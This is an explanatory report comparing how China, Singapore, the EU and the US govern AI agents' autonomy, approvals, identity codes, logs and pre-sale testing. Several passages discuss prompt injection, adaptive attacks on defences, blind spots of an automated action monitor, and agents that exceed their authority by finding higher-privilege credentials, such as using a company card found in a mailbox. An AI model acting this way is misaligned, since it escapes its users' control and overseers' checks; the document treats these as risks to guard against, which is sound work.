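*China AI Agent Rules* (2026), a blog post by Waxell, which sells approval software for agents, numbers the levels in the opposite order. Its highest level covers financial transactions, which need explicit human approval but are not banned.

| Action | Implementation Opinions | AlgeriaTech | Waxell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending money | No class assigned | Tier 1: user only | Tier 3: human approval |
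| Sending data outside the company | No class assigned | Tier 1: user only | Tier 3: human approval |
| Scheduling | No class assigned | Tier 3: autonomous | Tier 1: autonomous |

A client alert by Reed Smith, which some people cite as the source of the table, contains no levels and doesn't mention the Opinions. The rest of the policy also makes a ban implausible. It lists finance among the fields where the government wants more agents, includes "compliant payments" among the technologies to develop, and promotes agents that pay bills. The two accounts may still be sensible engineering advice, since most people would want an agent to check with them before it wires money, but they describe rules that a website made up rather than Chinese law.

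### Where Chinese products draw the line

Chinese companies have had to decide for themselves which actions need the user's consent. Zhang Ying, writing for Internet Law Review in September 2026, compared three consumer agents and found that they required consent for different actions.

Alipay, the payment app, launched an agent called Abao in June 2026. A user who switches to the AI version of the app authorises Abao by default to use every service that runs inside Alipay, and to read bills, orders and utility payments. To limit this, the user must turn services off one by one in the settings. Abao still asks for separate confirmation before sensitive actions, such as those involving payments or medical insurance.

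WeChat, the messaging app, gives its agent Xiaowei less freedom. Xiaowei can use a service only if both the service's developer and the user agree. WeChat also issues a separate payment card for the agent alone, so Xiaowei can't use the user's other payment permissions. Xiaowei doesn't publish posts or send mass messages for the user. In the terms of point 6, WeChat has reserved those actions for the user, although the Opinions didn't require it to.

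The rules for ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which comes with a phone that went on sale in September, focus on what app developers will accept. Developers can choose among seven kinds of restriction, such as banning screenshots or blocking the agent completely. After a 30-day notice period, the agent gradually gains access to the apps of developers who haven't objected. Zhang doubts that a developer's silence legally counts as consent.

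The companies roughly agree on when an agent may make payments without asking, but they differ widely on what it may read. Abao's default is convenient, but Zhang points out that most ordinary users won't open the settings, so they give access to their spending records without being well informed.

Chi Cheng, of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, proposed a similar division at a Fudan University seminar (Ning, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*). He suggested leaving low-risk errands such as ticket booking and information searches to the agent. Users would carry out or separately confirm high-risk acts, such as those that dispose of assets or concern a person's identity. This division is hard to apply because even a routine errand like ticket booking ends in a payment. Li Shigang, a law professor at Fudan, made a related objection to another speaker's proposed exception for "major" personal and property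 interests. He said people disagree about what is major, and a vague exception would make transactions less certain.

It is easier to decide what an agent may do without asking when a profession already has a settled idea of its own role. In May 2026 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published a guide to the use of agents in courts. It recommends agents for repetitive work such as serving documents, entering data and answering simple queries. It warns that judges could gradually lose their core powers to the software, and says that agents must only assist.

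### Singapore's framework

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI covers this question in much more detail than point 6. It is meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and has four parts.

Before deploying an agent, an organisation should ask whether it suits the task. That depends partly on how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent will handle sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The organisation should then restrict the agent to the tools and data it needs, make it follow fixed procedures where a task calls for them, and keep a way to take it offline. For the Lyon trip, the agent would have access to the conference invitation but not to the letter from the clinic.

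**Naming accountable people.** The framework asks organisations to divide responsibility among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, and to settle by contract what outside suppliers must do. It also recommends checkpoints at which the agent has to wait for a person's approval:

- high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
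- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task
- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

**Technical controls** apply throughout the agent's life. Developers build in limits on its tools and planning, test whether it follows policy and calls tools correctly, release it gradually, and monitor it afterwards.

Organisations should tell users what an agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact when something goes wrong. Staff who work with agents every day also need training in how agents typically fail, and they need to keep up their own skills so they can still judge the agents' work.

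Because approval can become a formality, the framework also recommends short requests that a person can understand in context, instead of long logs, and regular checks on whether the oversight still works. A firm that followed the framework would have the Lyon agent stop before paying. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary, have covered agents since version 1.2 came out in March 2026. They too recommend keeping human judgement in the process.

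### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems, and for most of those only from December 2027. It doesn't sort actions into classes. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
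- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. A recruiter could let an agent work through 400 applications and step in only when something looked wrong. The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

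Point 6 in China protects users' control over their own agents, while Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the rights of people who never chose the system, such as the drivers who applied to the haulage company.

Data protection law protects those drivers more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

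European data protection authorities have long held that an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having a manager simply click "approve", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023, holding that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender relies heavily on that score. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking might itself be the decision if the manager nearly always follows it. The United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule in 2025 and now allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data. The UK rule still depends on whether a person had a meaningful part in the decision.

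### Whether people read what they approve

All these rules depend on people sometimes using their power to refuse, and doing so at the right moment. Research on older technology gives reason to doubt that they will. Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. At that time, Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app. Only 17% of each group paid attention to the list during an installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

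Even people who pay attention can defer to the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

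Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many, even when they look at every case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

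The best recent data on agents come from programmers using Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and by default asks before it changes files or runs many commands. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. The figure doesn't show how many requests they read, since careful readers would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. But attention tends to slip when people see a long run of requests they are happy to accept, as these users do.

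Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, though people who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of a file, so their habits are a poor guide to how people will supervise an agent that spends money.

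### Fewer requests, spending limits and delays

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much unread requests matter. Suppose a system flags 90% of an agent's harmful actions and asks the user about each. The user reads a quarter of the requests, always refuses a harmful one after reading it, and approves the rest unread. Review then stops

0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225,

or 22.5% of harmful actions. If the user recognises only half of the harmful requests that he or she reads, which is roughly how the most experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, the share falls to about 11%.

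The usual solution is to have the system ask less often. Suppose it now asks only about actions that look irreversible. It flags 70% of harmful actions instead of 90%, but the requests are rare enough that the user reads 60% of them.

| | Many requests | Few requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Requests the user reads | 25% | 60% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 22.5% | 42% |
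| Harmful actions the user is never asked about | 10% | 30% |
| Stopped if the user reads everything | 90% | 70% |

The share of harmful actions that review stops nearly doubles. With 60% of requests read, the narrower system does better as long as it flags more than 37.5% of harmful actions (0.225 ÷ 0.60). However, three times as many harmful actions now go ahead without any request, and a user who would have read every request is worse off (last two rows). The loss is small if the extra unflagged actions are easy to undo, such as a wrong calendar entry. It could be large if an attacker works out which actions the system doesn't flag and writes a prompt injection that uses only those. The whole gain also depends on people reading a larger share of requests when they receive fewer, which is likely but only assumed here.

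An agent that asks only before irreversible actions could end up asking very rarely. In the same study of autonomy, Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But it can be hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. For example, if an agent types a passport number into a form on a hotel's website, nobody can undo the disclosure, even though filling in a form looks harmless.

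Software can also do the checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model examines actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, without asking the user. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even a 30% miss rate compares well with a person who reads a quarter of the requests, but this kind of checker has its own blind spots, which attackers can search for.

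Spending limits, such as the €700 card limit on the Lyon trip, work even when no one is watching the agent. They need to cover the total as well as each payment. An agent that may spend up to €50 per purchase without asking can spend €1,000 in twenty purchases, so a sensible rule might allow €50 per purchase and €150 a week.

An agent can give the user time to notice a mistake by announcing an action, waiting ten minutes or a day, and going ahead unless the user cancels. Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), a Chinese commentary on control systems for agents, describes software that checks every action before it runs and either delays risky ones or asks a person to confirm them. Delays suit bank transfers and bulk emails but work badly for booking the last cheap seat on a train. The user still has to read the announcement, but a day allows more chances to do so than a pop-up that blocks the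 screen mid-task.

The law can also provide the delay. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, so they can undo many of an agent's shopping mistakes. That right doesn't cover train tickets or hotel rooms for fixed dates, so the Lyon agent should ask before paying for either.

None of this helps if the agent doesn't ask when it should. On 6 November 2026, the China Academy of Industrial Internet published warnings about ten risks in the use of agents, including autonomous action beyond the agent's authority. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), 东方财富网's repost of a People's Daily Online article, quotes the academy's description of this risk. An agent that lacks the access it needs looks for credentials or functions with higher permissions and continues the task without the user's confirmation. This leaves no record of approval and can trigger dangerous operations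 such as deleting data. On the Lyon trip, if the payment failed at the €700 limit, the agent might find the details of a company card in the mailbox and use that card instead. Even a user who read every request wouldn't notice, because the agent never asked to use the second card. The only reliable protection is to set the agent's technical permissions so that it can't reach that card.

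## Identity, permissions and records of what an agent did

A €700 spending limit on an agent works only if software refuses any payment that would exceed it. The model is a poor place for that check because it makes mistakes and attackers try to fool it. Engineers therefore build the limit into the systems around the model: the credentials the agent holds, the services that accept or reject them, and the logs that each side keeps. China has a detailed national plan for this, which includes identity codes for agents and a rule that app developers must agree before an agent operates their apps. The US government is still collecting views on agent identity. The EU requires logs from high-risk systems but has no identity scheme for agents.

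### Buying one train ticket

Suppose the train ticket for the Lyon trip costs €140. In a well-designed system the purchase would take five steps, though many shops and agents still skip some of them.

The agent first proves which agent it is. Its program holds a private key, a long secret number, and a registrar has published a matching public key next to the agent's name. The rail site sends a random number, the program signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. This stops an impostor who doesn't have the key but not a thief who has copied it, so registrars need a quick way to cancel keys. The check also can't show whether the agent is behaving well, because an agent that has just obeyed a malicious instruction on a hotel page would still pass.

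The rail site also has to check whose authority the agent carries, so the traveller signs a mandate that names the agent, the trip, the dates and the €700 limit. The mandate stops an agent from claiming to act for someone who never asked it to, and it makes it harder for an agent with many customers to use one customer's authority for another's errand. How well it does this depends on its wording. If the agent drafts the mandate and the traveller signs without reading it, the signature is weak evidence that the traveller agreed to its terms.

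The agent then receives a narrow, temporary permission. The bank reads the mandate and issues a token, a string of characters that the agent uses in place of the card number. The token allows a single payment of up to €140 to the rail company within the next ten minutes, so it is of little use to a thief. But many services offer only broad permissions. A mailbox may let its owner grant access to all messages or none, even when the agent needs only one invitation.

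When the agent pays, the bank compares the charge with the token and refuses a charge of €141, a charge from a different seller or a second attempt. Nothing the model writes can change the result. But the bank can't tell whether the ticket is for the right week.

Finally, the bank, the rail site and the agent's program each record the agent's identity, the mandate, the token, the charge and the time. If the agent bought something outside the mandate, the traveller can prove it, and if the traveller did authorise the purchase, the provider can prove that. To make tampering visible, the program can link the entries. For each event *e*, it stores a fingerprint *h*, calculated from that event and the previous fingerprint:

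*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Here H is a function that turns any data into a short code, or fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The owner of the log could still recalculate the whole chain, so somebody else should hold a copy of a recent fingerprint. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it.

Records get harder to follow when agents call other agents. People's Daily Online reported that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed this problem at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. He said apps were relatively easy to regulate because officials could decide whether a store might list them. Agents learn, change and call on other agents, which he said makes it difficult to assign responsibility. One technical remedy is to let each agent pass on only part of its own authority. The Lyon agent might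 give a hotel agent a mandate for €500 and two nights, which the hotel agent could narrow further but not widen.

### Why a limited permission is safer than an instruction

Prompt injection is the main reason it isn't enough simply to tell the agent, in its standing instructions, never to spend more than €700 and never to obey commands it finds on web pages.

Older software can usually keep commands and data apart. A database, for example, can accept a customer's name through a separate channel, so that it never runs the name as a command. A language model receives the provider's instructions, the user's request and the text of a hotel page as one run of text, and must infer from context which parts to follow. Developers can label the hotel page as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands inside it, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. Telling the model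 to be careful doesn't rule it out either, because the model processes that warning as part of the same text.

Low failure rates add up over repeated attacks, as they do over the steps of a long task. An agent that resists 99% of prompt injections has about a 63% chance of following at least one of 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These results are a good reason to distrust a low rate measured on a fixed list of known attacks. They don't give the failure rate of a current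 commercial agent, whose attackers may get fewer tries and know less about its defences.

A token limits the damage even when the attack works. An attacker who takes over the Lyon agent while it holds only the €140 rail token can't send the money to anyone but the rail company. Permissions can protect data too. The programmer Simon Willison has argued that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. The Lyon agent has all three. Its provider could split the job between one part that reads the mailbox and passes on only the dates and the venue, and another that browses hotels without access to the mailbox. An attacker could then no longer use a hotel page to get the letter from the clinic.

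It could still persuade the agent to book an overpriced room for €500, which the mandate allows. Narrow permissions work best against theft and leaks, and do little to prevent bad judgement. They also make an agent less useful, since one without access to the mailbox can't find the invitation.

### China's seven standards

China's standards for connecting agents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series, deal mainly with identity. The State Administration for Market Regulation released them on 26 June 2026, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The China Electronics Standardization Institute brought together more than 70 companies for the work, under the industry ministry's guidance. The Z marks a guidance document, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it.

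The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes each part. The last column below shows how each part applies to the Lyon trip.

| Part | Subject | In the Lyon trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall architecture | Separates the roles of traveller, agents, identity service, directory and outside tools |
| 2 | Identity codes | Gives the travel agent a code that no other agent has |
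| 3 | Identity management: registration, accounts, credentials, authentication | Lets the travel agent prove that the code is its own |
| 4 | Description of what an agent can do | A hotel agent lists room bookings in Lyon |
| 5 | Discovery | The travel agent finds the hotel agent |
| 6 | Interaction, in pairs, in groups or both | The two agents settle on a room |
| 7 | Use of external tools | The travel agent queries the rail timetable |

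A developer registers its agent with an identity service, which verifies it, opens an account, assigns the code and issues credentials. The service can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity. Before two agents interact, each must authenticate the other, and access to agents and tools depends on the result. The ministry expects users to be able to see who an agent is, what it can do and how far to trust it.

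This covers the first step of the ticket purchase thoroughly and the permission step in part. The ministry's explanation has much less detail on the traveller's mandate. Its account of the architecture describes the user as starting tasks and receiving results. A rail site that follows the standards should be able to identify the agent calling it, but it might not be able to tell that the user set a €700 limit.

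Registrars issued the first batch of more than 2,000 codes for agents in key industries at a meeting in Beijing in July, according to a Yicai report based on state television. The report also mentions an English translation of the standards and plans for Russian and Arabic versions, so China evidently wants other countries to use them.

Point 4 of the Implementation Opinions goes further and calls on the government to "explore" registration platforms where agents would have digital identities, declare their capabilities and be searchable. In Geopolitechs's translation, the platforms would also hold information on each agent's developer, operation, protocols and compliance certificates. Such a register could let the rail site quickly check whether a company is responsible for an unfamiliar agent. The Opinions don't make registration compulsory or specify who would verify the declared capabilities.

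Phones are the first consumer products affected by the codes. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents, which also covers testing and updates. As National Business Daily quotes it, agents used on these devices should have a unique identity code "with reference to" the seven standards. The ministry therefore expects agents to have a code but seems to leave some freedom over its format.

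The Shanghai Securities News reported that the code would make an agent's behaviour traceable across the whole network, which goes beyond the quoted wording. A code identifies an agent, but it helps investigators only if the shops, banks and apps the agent uses record it.

### Points 7 to 9 of the Implementation Opinions

Identity codes don't restrain an agent. Three other points of the Opinions deal with its behavior and components, though they mostly set research and development tasks.

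Point 7 calls for rules embedded in agents and for behavioural guardrails (software that checks or blocks actions) so that agents act lawfully in public, private and specialised settings. A guardrail on the Lyon agent might stop it from entering a passport number on any site not shown to need one. Point 7 also proposes exploring blockchain and related technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key applications. A blockchain is a linked log like the one above, but several parties hold copies, so no single company can secretly rewrite it. The copies also make personal data very hard to delete, so a sensible design would put only fingerprints of the entries on the shared log.

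Point 8 covers security inside the agent. It calls for research on data protection, encryption, attack detection, permission management and behavioural controls, and for ways to test them. The dangers it lists include poisoned training data, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and loss of control over a running agent. It doesn't require providers to give agents only the permissions they need for the job, though that measure would probably help the Lyon traveller most.

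Point 9 extends the work to the supply chain, with security standards for an agent's whole life cycle and closer management of its access to models, its calls to other programs and its extension tools. For example, the developer of a hotel search tool could sell it to a new owner who adds code that copies every traveller's dates. Thousands of agents might use that tool, and their providers would have no easy way to notice. Point 9 also proposes exploring an information-sharing and early-warning system, through which the first provider to find the problem could alert the others.

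### Open protocols and the American initiative

Agents outside China already connect to tools through open protocols, which are published formats that any company may use. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A tool that supports MCP lists its functions, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and the agent's program sends requests in the same format. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a "card" with its skills, address and login method. MCP therefore covers much of the same material as part 7 of the Chinese series, and A2A overlaps with parts 4 to 6.

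The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology considers these protocols insufficient and says there is no international consensus on them. Part of the criticism is fair. MCP's rules for issuing tokens are optional, and the protocol can't stop an agent from asking for more access than it needs. The model also reads tool descriptions as text, so a malicious tool can include a prompt injection in its description. The Chinese standards don't obviously solve this either, because a registered tool with a valid identity can still contain malicious text.

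If there were two incompatible systems, a Chinese phone assistant could have trouble booking a European hotel. Geopolitechs reports that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has launched an association for agent protocols whose members include the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo. The association plans to work with the standards bodies for the web and the internet. Its membership and plans make a complete split less likely, although point 3 of the Opinions promotes China's own Agent Interconnection Protocol.

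The US government wants industry to lead on standards for agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced a programme run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols maintained by a community, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's page *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, its aims include making agents work securely for their users and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Both governments treat these standards partly as industrial policy.

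A separate NIST body, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, is working on the details of purchases like the ticket example. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper consisting largely of questions for companies. It asks what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. It also asks how to issue, update and revoke keys. The paper's official record, NIST (2026), adds questions on authorisation, auditing, controls against prompt injection, and non-repudiation, meaning that a party can't later deny what it did.

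Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. According to NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has published a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis. It still plans a project to demonstrate the technology. The United States therefore has no official counterpart to China's identity codes. An advantage of consulting first is that nobody has much experience with agents that hire other agents, and a format fixed too early could be hard to change.

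### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates the last step of the purchase, keeping a record, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it after release. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

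The Act lists the events to record only for systems that identify people remotely. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

The haulage company's agent from the earlier example would come under the logging duties from December 2027 if it ranked job applicants. A useful log would contain the manager's request, the model version, the applications the agent read, the ranking and any changes the manager made. A driver who complains after seven months might find that both companies have deleted their logs, because keeping them for six months can be enough under the Act. Keeping logs for longer can also be a problem, because 400 applications contain a great deal of personal data and the GDPR doesn't let companies keep such data longer than they need it.

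The agent that books the Lyon trip is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 doesn't apply to it. The bank and the rail company will keep records of the payment and the ticket, but only the agent's provider can record which web page led the agent to choose the wrong date.

### Traceability against privacy

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute over the Lyon trip also shows where the traveller slept, who they met and perhaps that they are ill. Anyone who can combine logs from several services can follow a person through much of the day.

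In China, how much an agent's identity code reveals about a user will depend on what counts as one agent. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says each code belongs to a single agent, but it doesn't make clear whether that means a product, such as the Doubao assistant, or the copy on each phone. Millions of people would share a product code, so it would reveal little about any of them. A code for each copy would permanently identify the phone's owner, and shops could use it to match their records. The first 2,000 codes look more like they are for products or company systems, since individual phones would need many millions.

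Chinese authorities could often connect an agent with a person anyway. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security agencies, and many online services must verify their users' real identities. European police can demand logs too, but courts and independent data protection authorities can block or limit those demands. Outside checks on China's security agencies are much weaker. A system that makes agents traceable for consumer protection could be used for political surveillance with very little change.

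People who favour strong identities can reply that users also need the records. Without a log, a traveller in a dispute with the provider has only their own word as evidence, and a registrar can't suspend a fraudulent agent it can't recognise. This is a good argument for keeping records, but one party doesn't need to hold them all.

NIST has asked about agent identities that last for only one task. An agent with a new identity for each task would be hard to track from shop to shop, but a bad agent could also return more easily under a new name. A registrar could solve that problem by giving the agent a different identifier for each service and keeping a list that connects them, to be released only under a court order. This would keep shops and advertisers from tracking the user, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the registrar or from a government that can order it to hand over the list.

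Xiang Ligang, who chairs a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told the Shanghai Securities News that agents should work on the device where possible and delete data from the cloud as soon as they have used it. But a provider that deletes everything can't investigate a mistake. It could instead leave the full log on the phone and keep only the fingerprints. In a dispute, the traveller could then reveal one entry, and the provider could check that nobody had altered it. A traveller who lost the phone without a backup would also lose the evidence.

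### App developers' consent and users' choice

Even when a user has authorized an agent, an app's developer may not have to let it in. China's November notice leaves that choice to developers. It directs app stores to have developers declare whether they agree to agents operating their apps, Xinhua reported. Developers sign the declaration electronically, and an agent may not force access to an app without declared consent, according to People's Daily Online.

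The rule appears to treat a developer's silence as refusal, the reverse of ByteDance's policy for the Doubao assistant. ByteDance might argue that an agent which taps the screen with the user's permission isn't forcing anything. But if that's right, the rule has little effect, because tapping the screen is how an agent operates an app that hasn't opened a connection for it. The question already affects products on sale. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026) counted five approved phone models by the end of September.

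App developers have good reasons to want a say in whether agents can use their apps. An agent that reads the screen of a chat app also sees messages from people who never agreed to it. A bank's app may be unable to tell the user's agent from a fraudster's program, and the bank may have to refund losses from fraud. With a signed declaration, everyone at least knows in advance whether agents are allowed, and a developer that has agreed to them can prepare a connection that is safer than simulated taps.

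For users, the argument is that they may open their own accounts, read their own orders and buy what they like, so it isn't obvious why they should need the shop's consent to have an agent do these things for them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in the United States in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity's shopping agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user.

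Competition makes the Chinese consent rule more troubling. When ByteDance released an early Doubao phone in December 2025, WeChat and other large apps soon restricted it, and ByteDance switched off some of its functions. Security was a plausible reason, but the companies that run these apps also had plans for AI assistants. WeChat and Alipay now have their own agents and can use the rule to keep rivals out. Neither Xinhua nor People's Daily Online mentions any duty on developers to explain a refusal or to treat outside agents like their own.

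A fairer rule could let developers block agents from making payments or accessing other people's messages, but require them to let an agent read the user's own orders and bookings. It could also require an app that opens a function to its own agent to open it to outside agents that meet the same security tests. The EU's Digital Markets Act partly does this by requiring the largest platforms to give rivals access to functions of their operating systems, though it doesn't generally oblige an ordinary shop to accept an agent. Players lose little if a small game refuses agents, but a refusal by WeChat would prevent rival assistants from handling the app that many people in China use to chat, pay and book taxis.

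## Testing and approval before sale, and control of updates

A spending limit or a consent check protects people only if the company builds it properly. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology now requires phone makers to provide some evidence of this before they sell a phone with a preinstalled agent, and it also reviews later updates to the agent. In the EU, most providers of high-risk AI will check their own products. US federal testing of general-purpose models has been largely voluntary. All three approaches rely on tests, which prove less about an agent than about a simple appliance, especially after someone replaces the agent's model.

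### Which devices the Chinese notice covers

The ministry's notice of 6 November 2026 applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices sold with a preinstalled agent. Its definition of an agent, which People's Daily Online quotes, repeats the five capabilities in the Implementation Opinions. The ministry has licensed phones for many years, but according to the Shanghai Securities News it had never systematically included preinstalled agents in that process before.

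If the agent that books the Lyon trip comes with the phone, the phone's maker has to get it through the tests. If the traveller uses the same agent through a website on a laptop, the notice probably doesn't apply. Developers of agents that people download from an app store must verify that the agent works with each device and operating system, the Shanghai Securities News reports, and list the compatible models in the agent's settings. App stores must not offer the agent for other models. If an agent already in the store is unsafe or its developer hasn't verified it, the store must set a deadline for fixing the problem or take the agent down.

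This boundary has little to do with risk, since an agent on a website can spend as much money as one on a phone. It follows the ministry's existing powers over telecom equipment. Phones are still a sensible place to start, because they hold people's messages, location and payment apps, and because there are so many of them. Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, put shipments of smart devices at more than 100 million in the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily Online. The State Council wants new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030.

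### From the laboratory to the licence

The notice is enforced through the network access licence, which China's Telecommunications Regulations require for any phone sold for use on the public network. The maker applies to the ministry with a test report from an approved laboratory, and the ministry has 60 days to decide. Anyone who sells unlicensed phones risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A ministry's notice, like the Implementation Opinions, can't create penalties of its own, but under the licensing rules a maker can't lawfully sell a phone that fails the tests.

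The passage on licensing, which National Business Daily quotes at length, adds several steps to the old procedure.

**Compatibility testing.** The maker must verify, under "relevant standards", that the agent and the device work properly together. This seems to cover more than whether the agent can open the calendar. Xinhua lists the areas that makers must manage when they fit an agent to a device: the use of permissions, communications, network and data security, users' rights and task execution. A thorough laboratory might therefore check that the Lyon agent can't open the mailbox without permission and that pressing "stop" stops a payment.

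The maker must have the device assessed for fraud risk and its anti-fraud functions tested before it gets a licence. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud already requires telecom and internet companies to assess new services in this way. The requirement matters more for agents, because a swindler may now only have to deceive the software rather than the phone's owner. A useful test would be to send the phone a fake message from the owner's bank and see whether the agent makes a payment.

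The device must also meet requirements on "important communications", which in Chinese telecom rules usually means keeping communications working for the state and in emergencies.

The maker must keep the product the same before and after it receives the licence. Otherwise, a company could send the laboratory an agent that asks before every payment and then sell one that asks less often. A kettle stays the same if it is made with the same parts, but this is harder to define for an agent whose model runs on a remote server, because the maker can change the model without touching the phone. A sensible minimum is that the phones people buy have the permissions and safeguards described in the test report.

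If the device changes in a major way, the maker must report the change to the ministry and have the device tested again as required. The quoted passage doesn't define "major". Giving an agent the power to make payments should surely count. It is harder to say whether replacing the model but keeping the same interface counts, although that could change the agent's behaviour far more.

Much depends on the "relevant standards", but standards for judging agents are still immature. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, is developing one for agents in connected devices, with support from a Chinese government research academy and a Beijing university. ITU's work programme gives the end of 2028 as the target date for this standard, *Evaluation framework and indicators of IoT AI agent services*. Until then, Chinese laboratories will have to rely on national and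 industry standards. Xiang Ligang, the industry alliance chairman, told the Shanghai Securities News that the hardest problem was reliability in an open environment, where an agent must handle all sorts of app screens and vague user instructions. He wants a compulsory national standard that would make an independent security audit a condition of network access.

### Updates to phones already in use

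The Shanghai Securities News reports that some phone makers used to release new functions through online updates and file the paperwork afterwards. The notice is meant to end this practice for agents. News reports agree that the maker must first prepare a plan and that experts must assess the update before the maker formally offers it to users. Xinhua mentions no step between the plan and the assessment, but People's Daily Online says the maker carries out the update and reports on it before the experts meet.

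The longer sequence is probably right, since it includes everything in the shorter one:

1. The maker files a plan with the ministry, stating when the update will happen, how many devices and which users it will reach, and what safeguards apply.
2. It carries out the update.
3. It files a report on how the update went.
4. The ministry organises an expert assessment and collects opinions.
5. The maker formally offers the new service to users.

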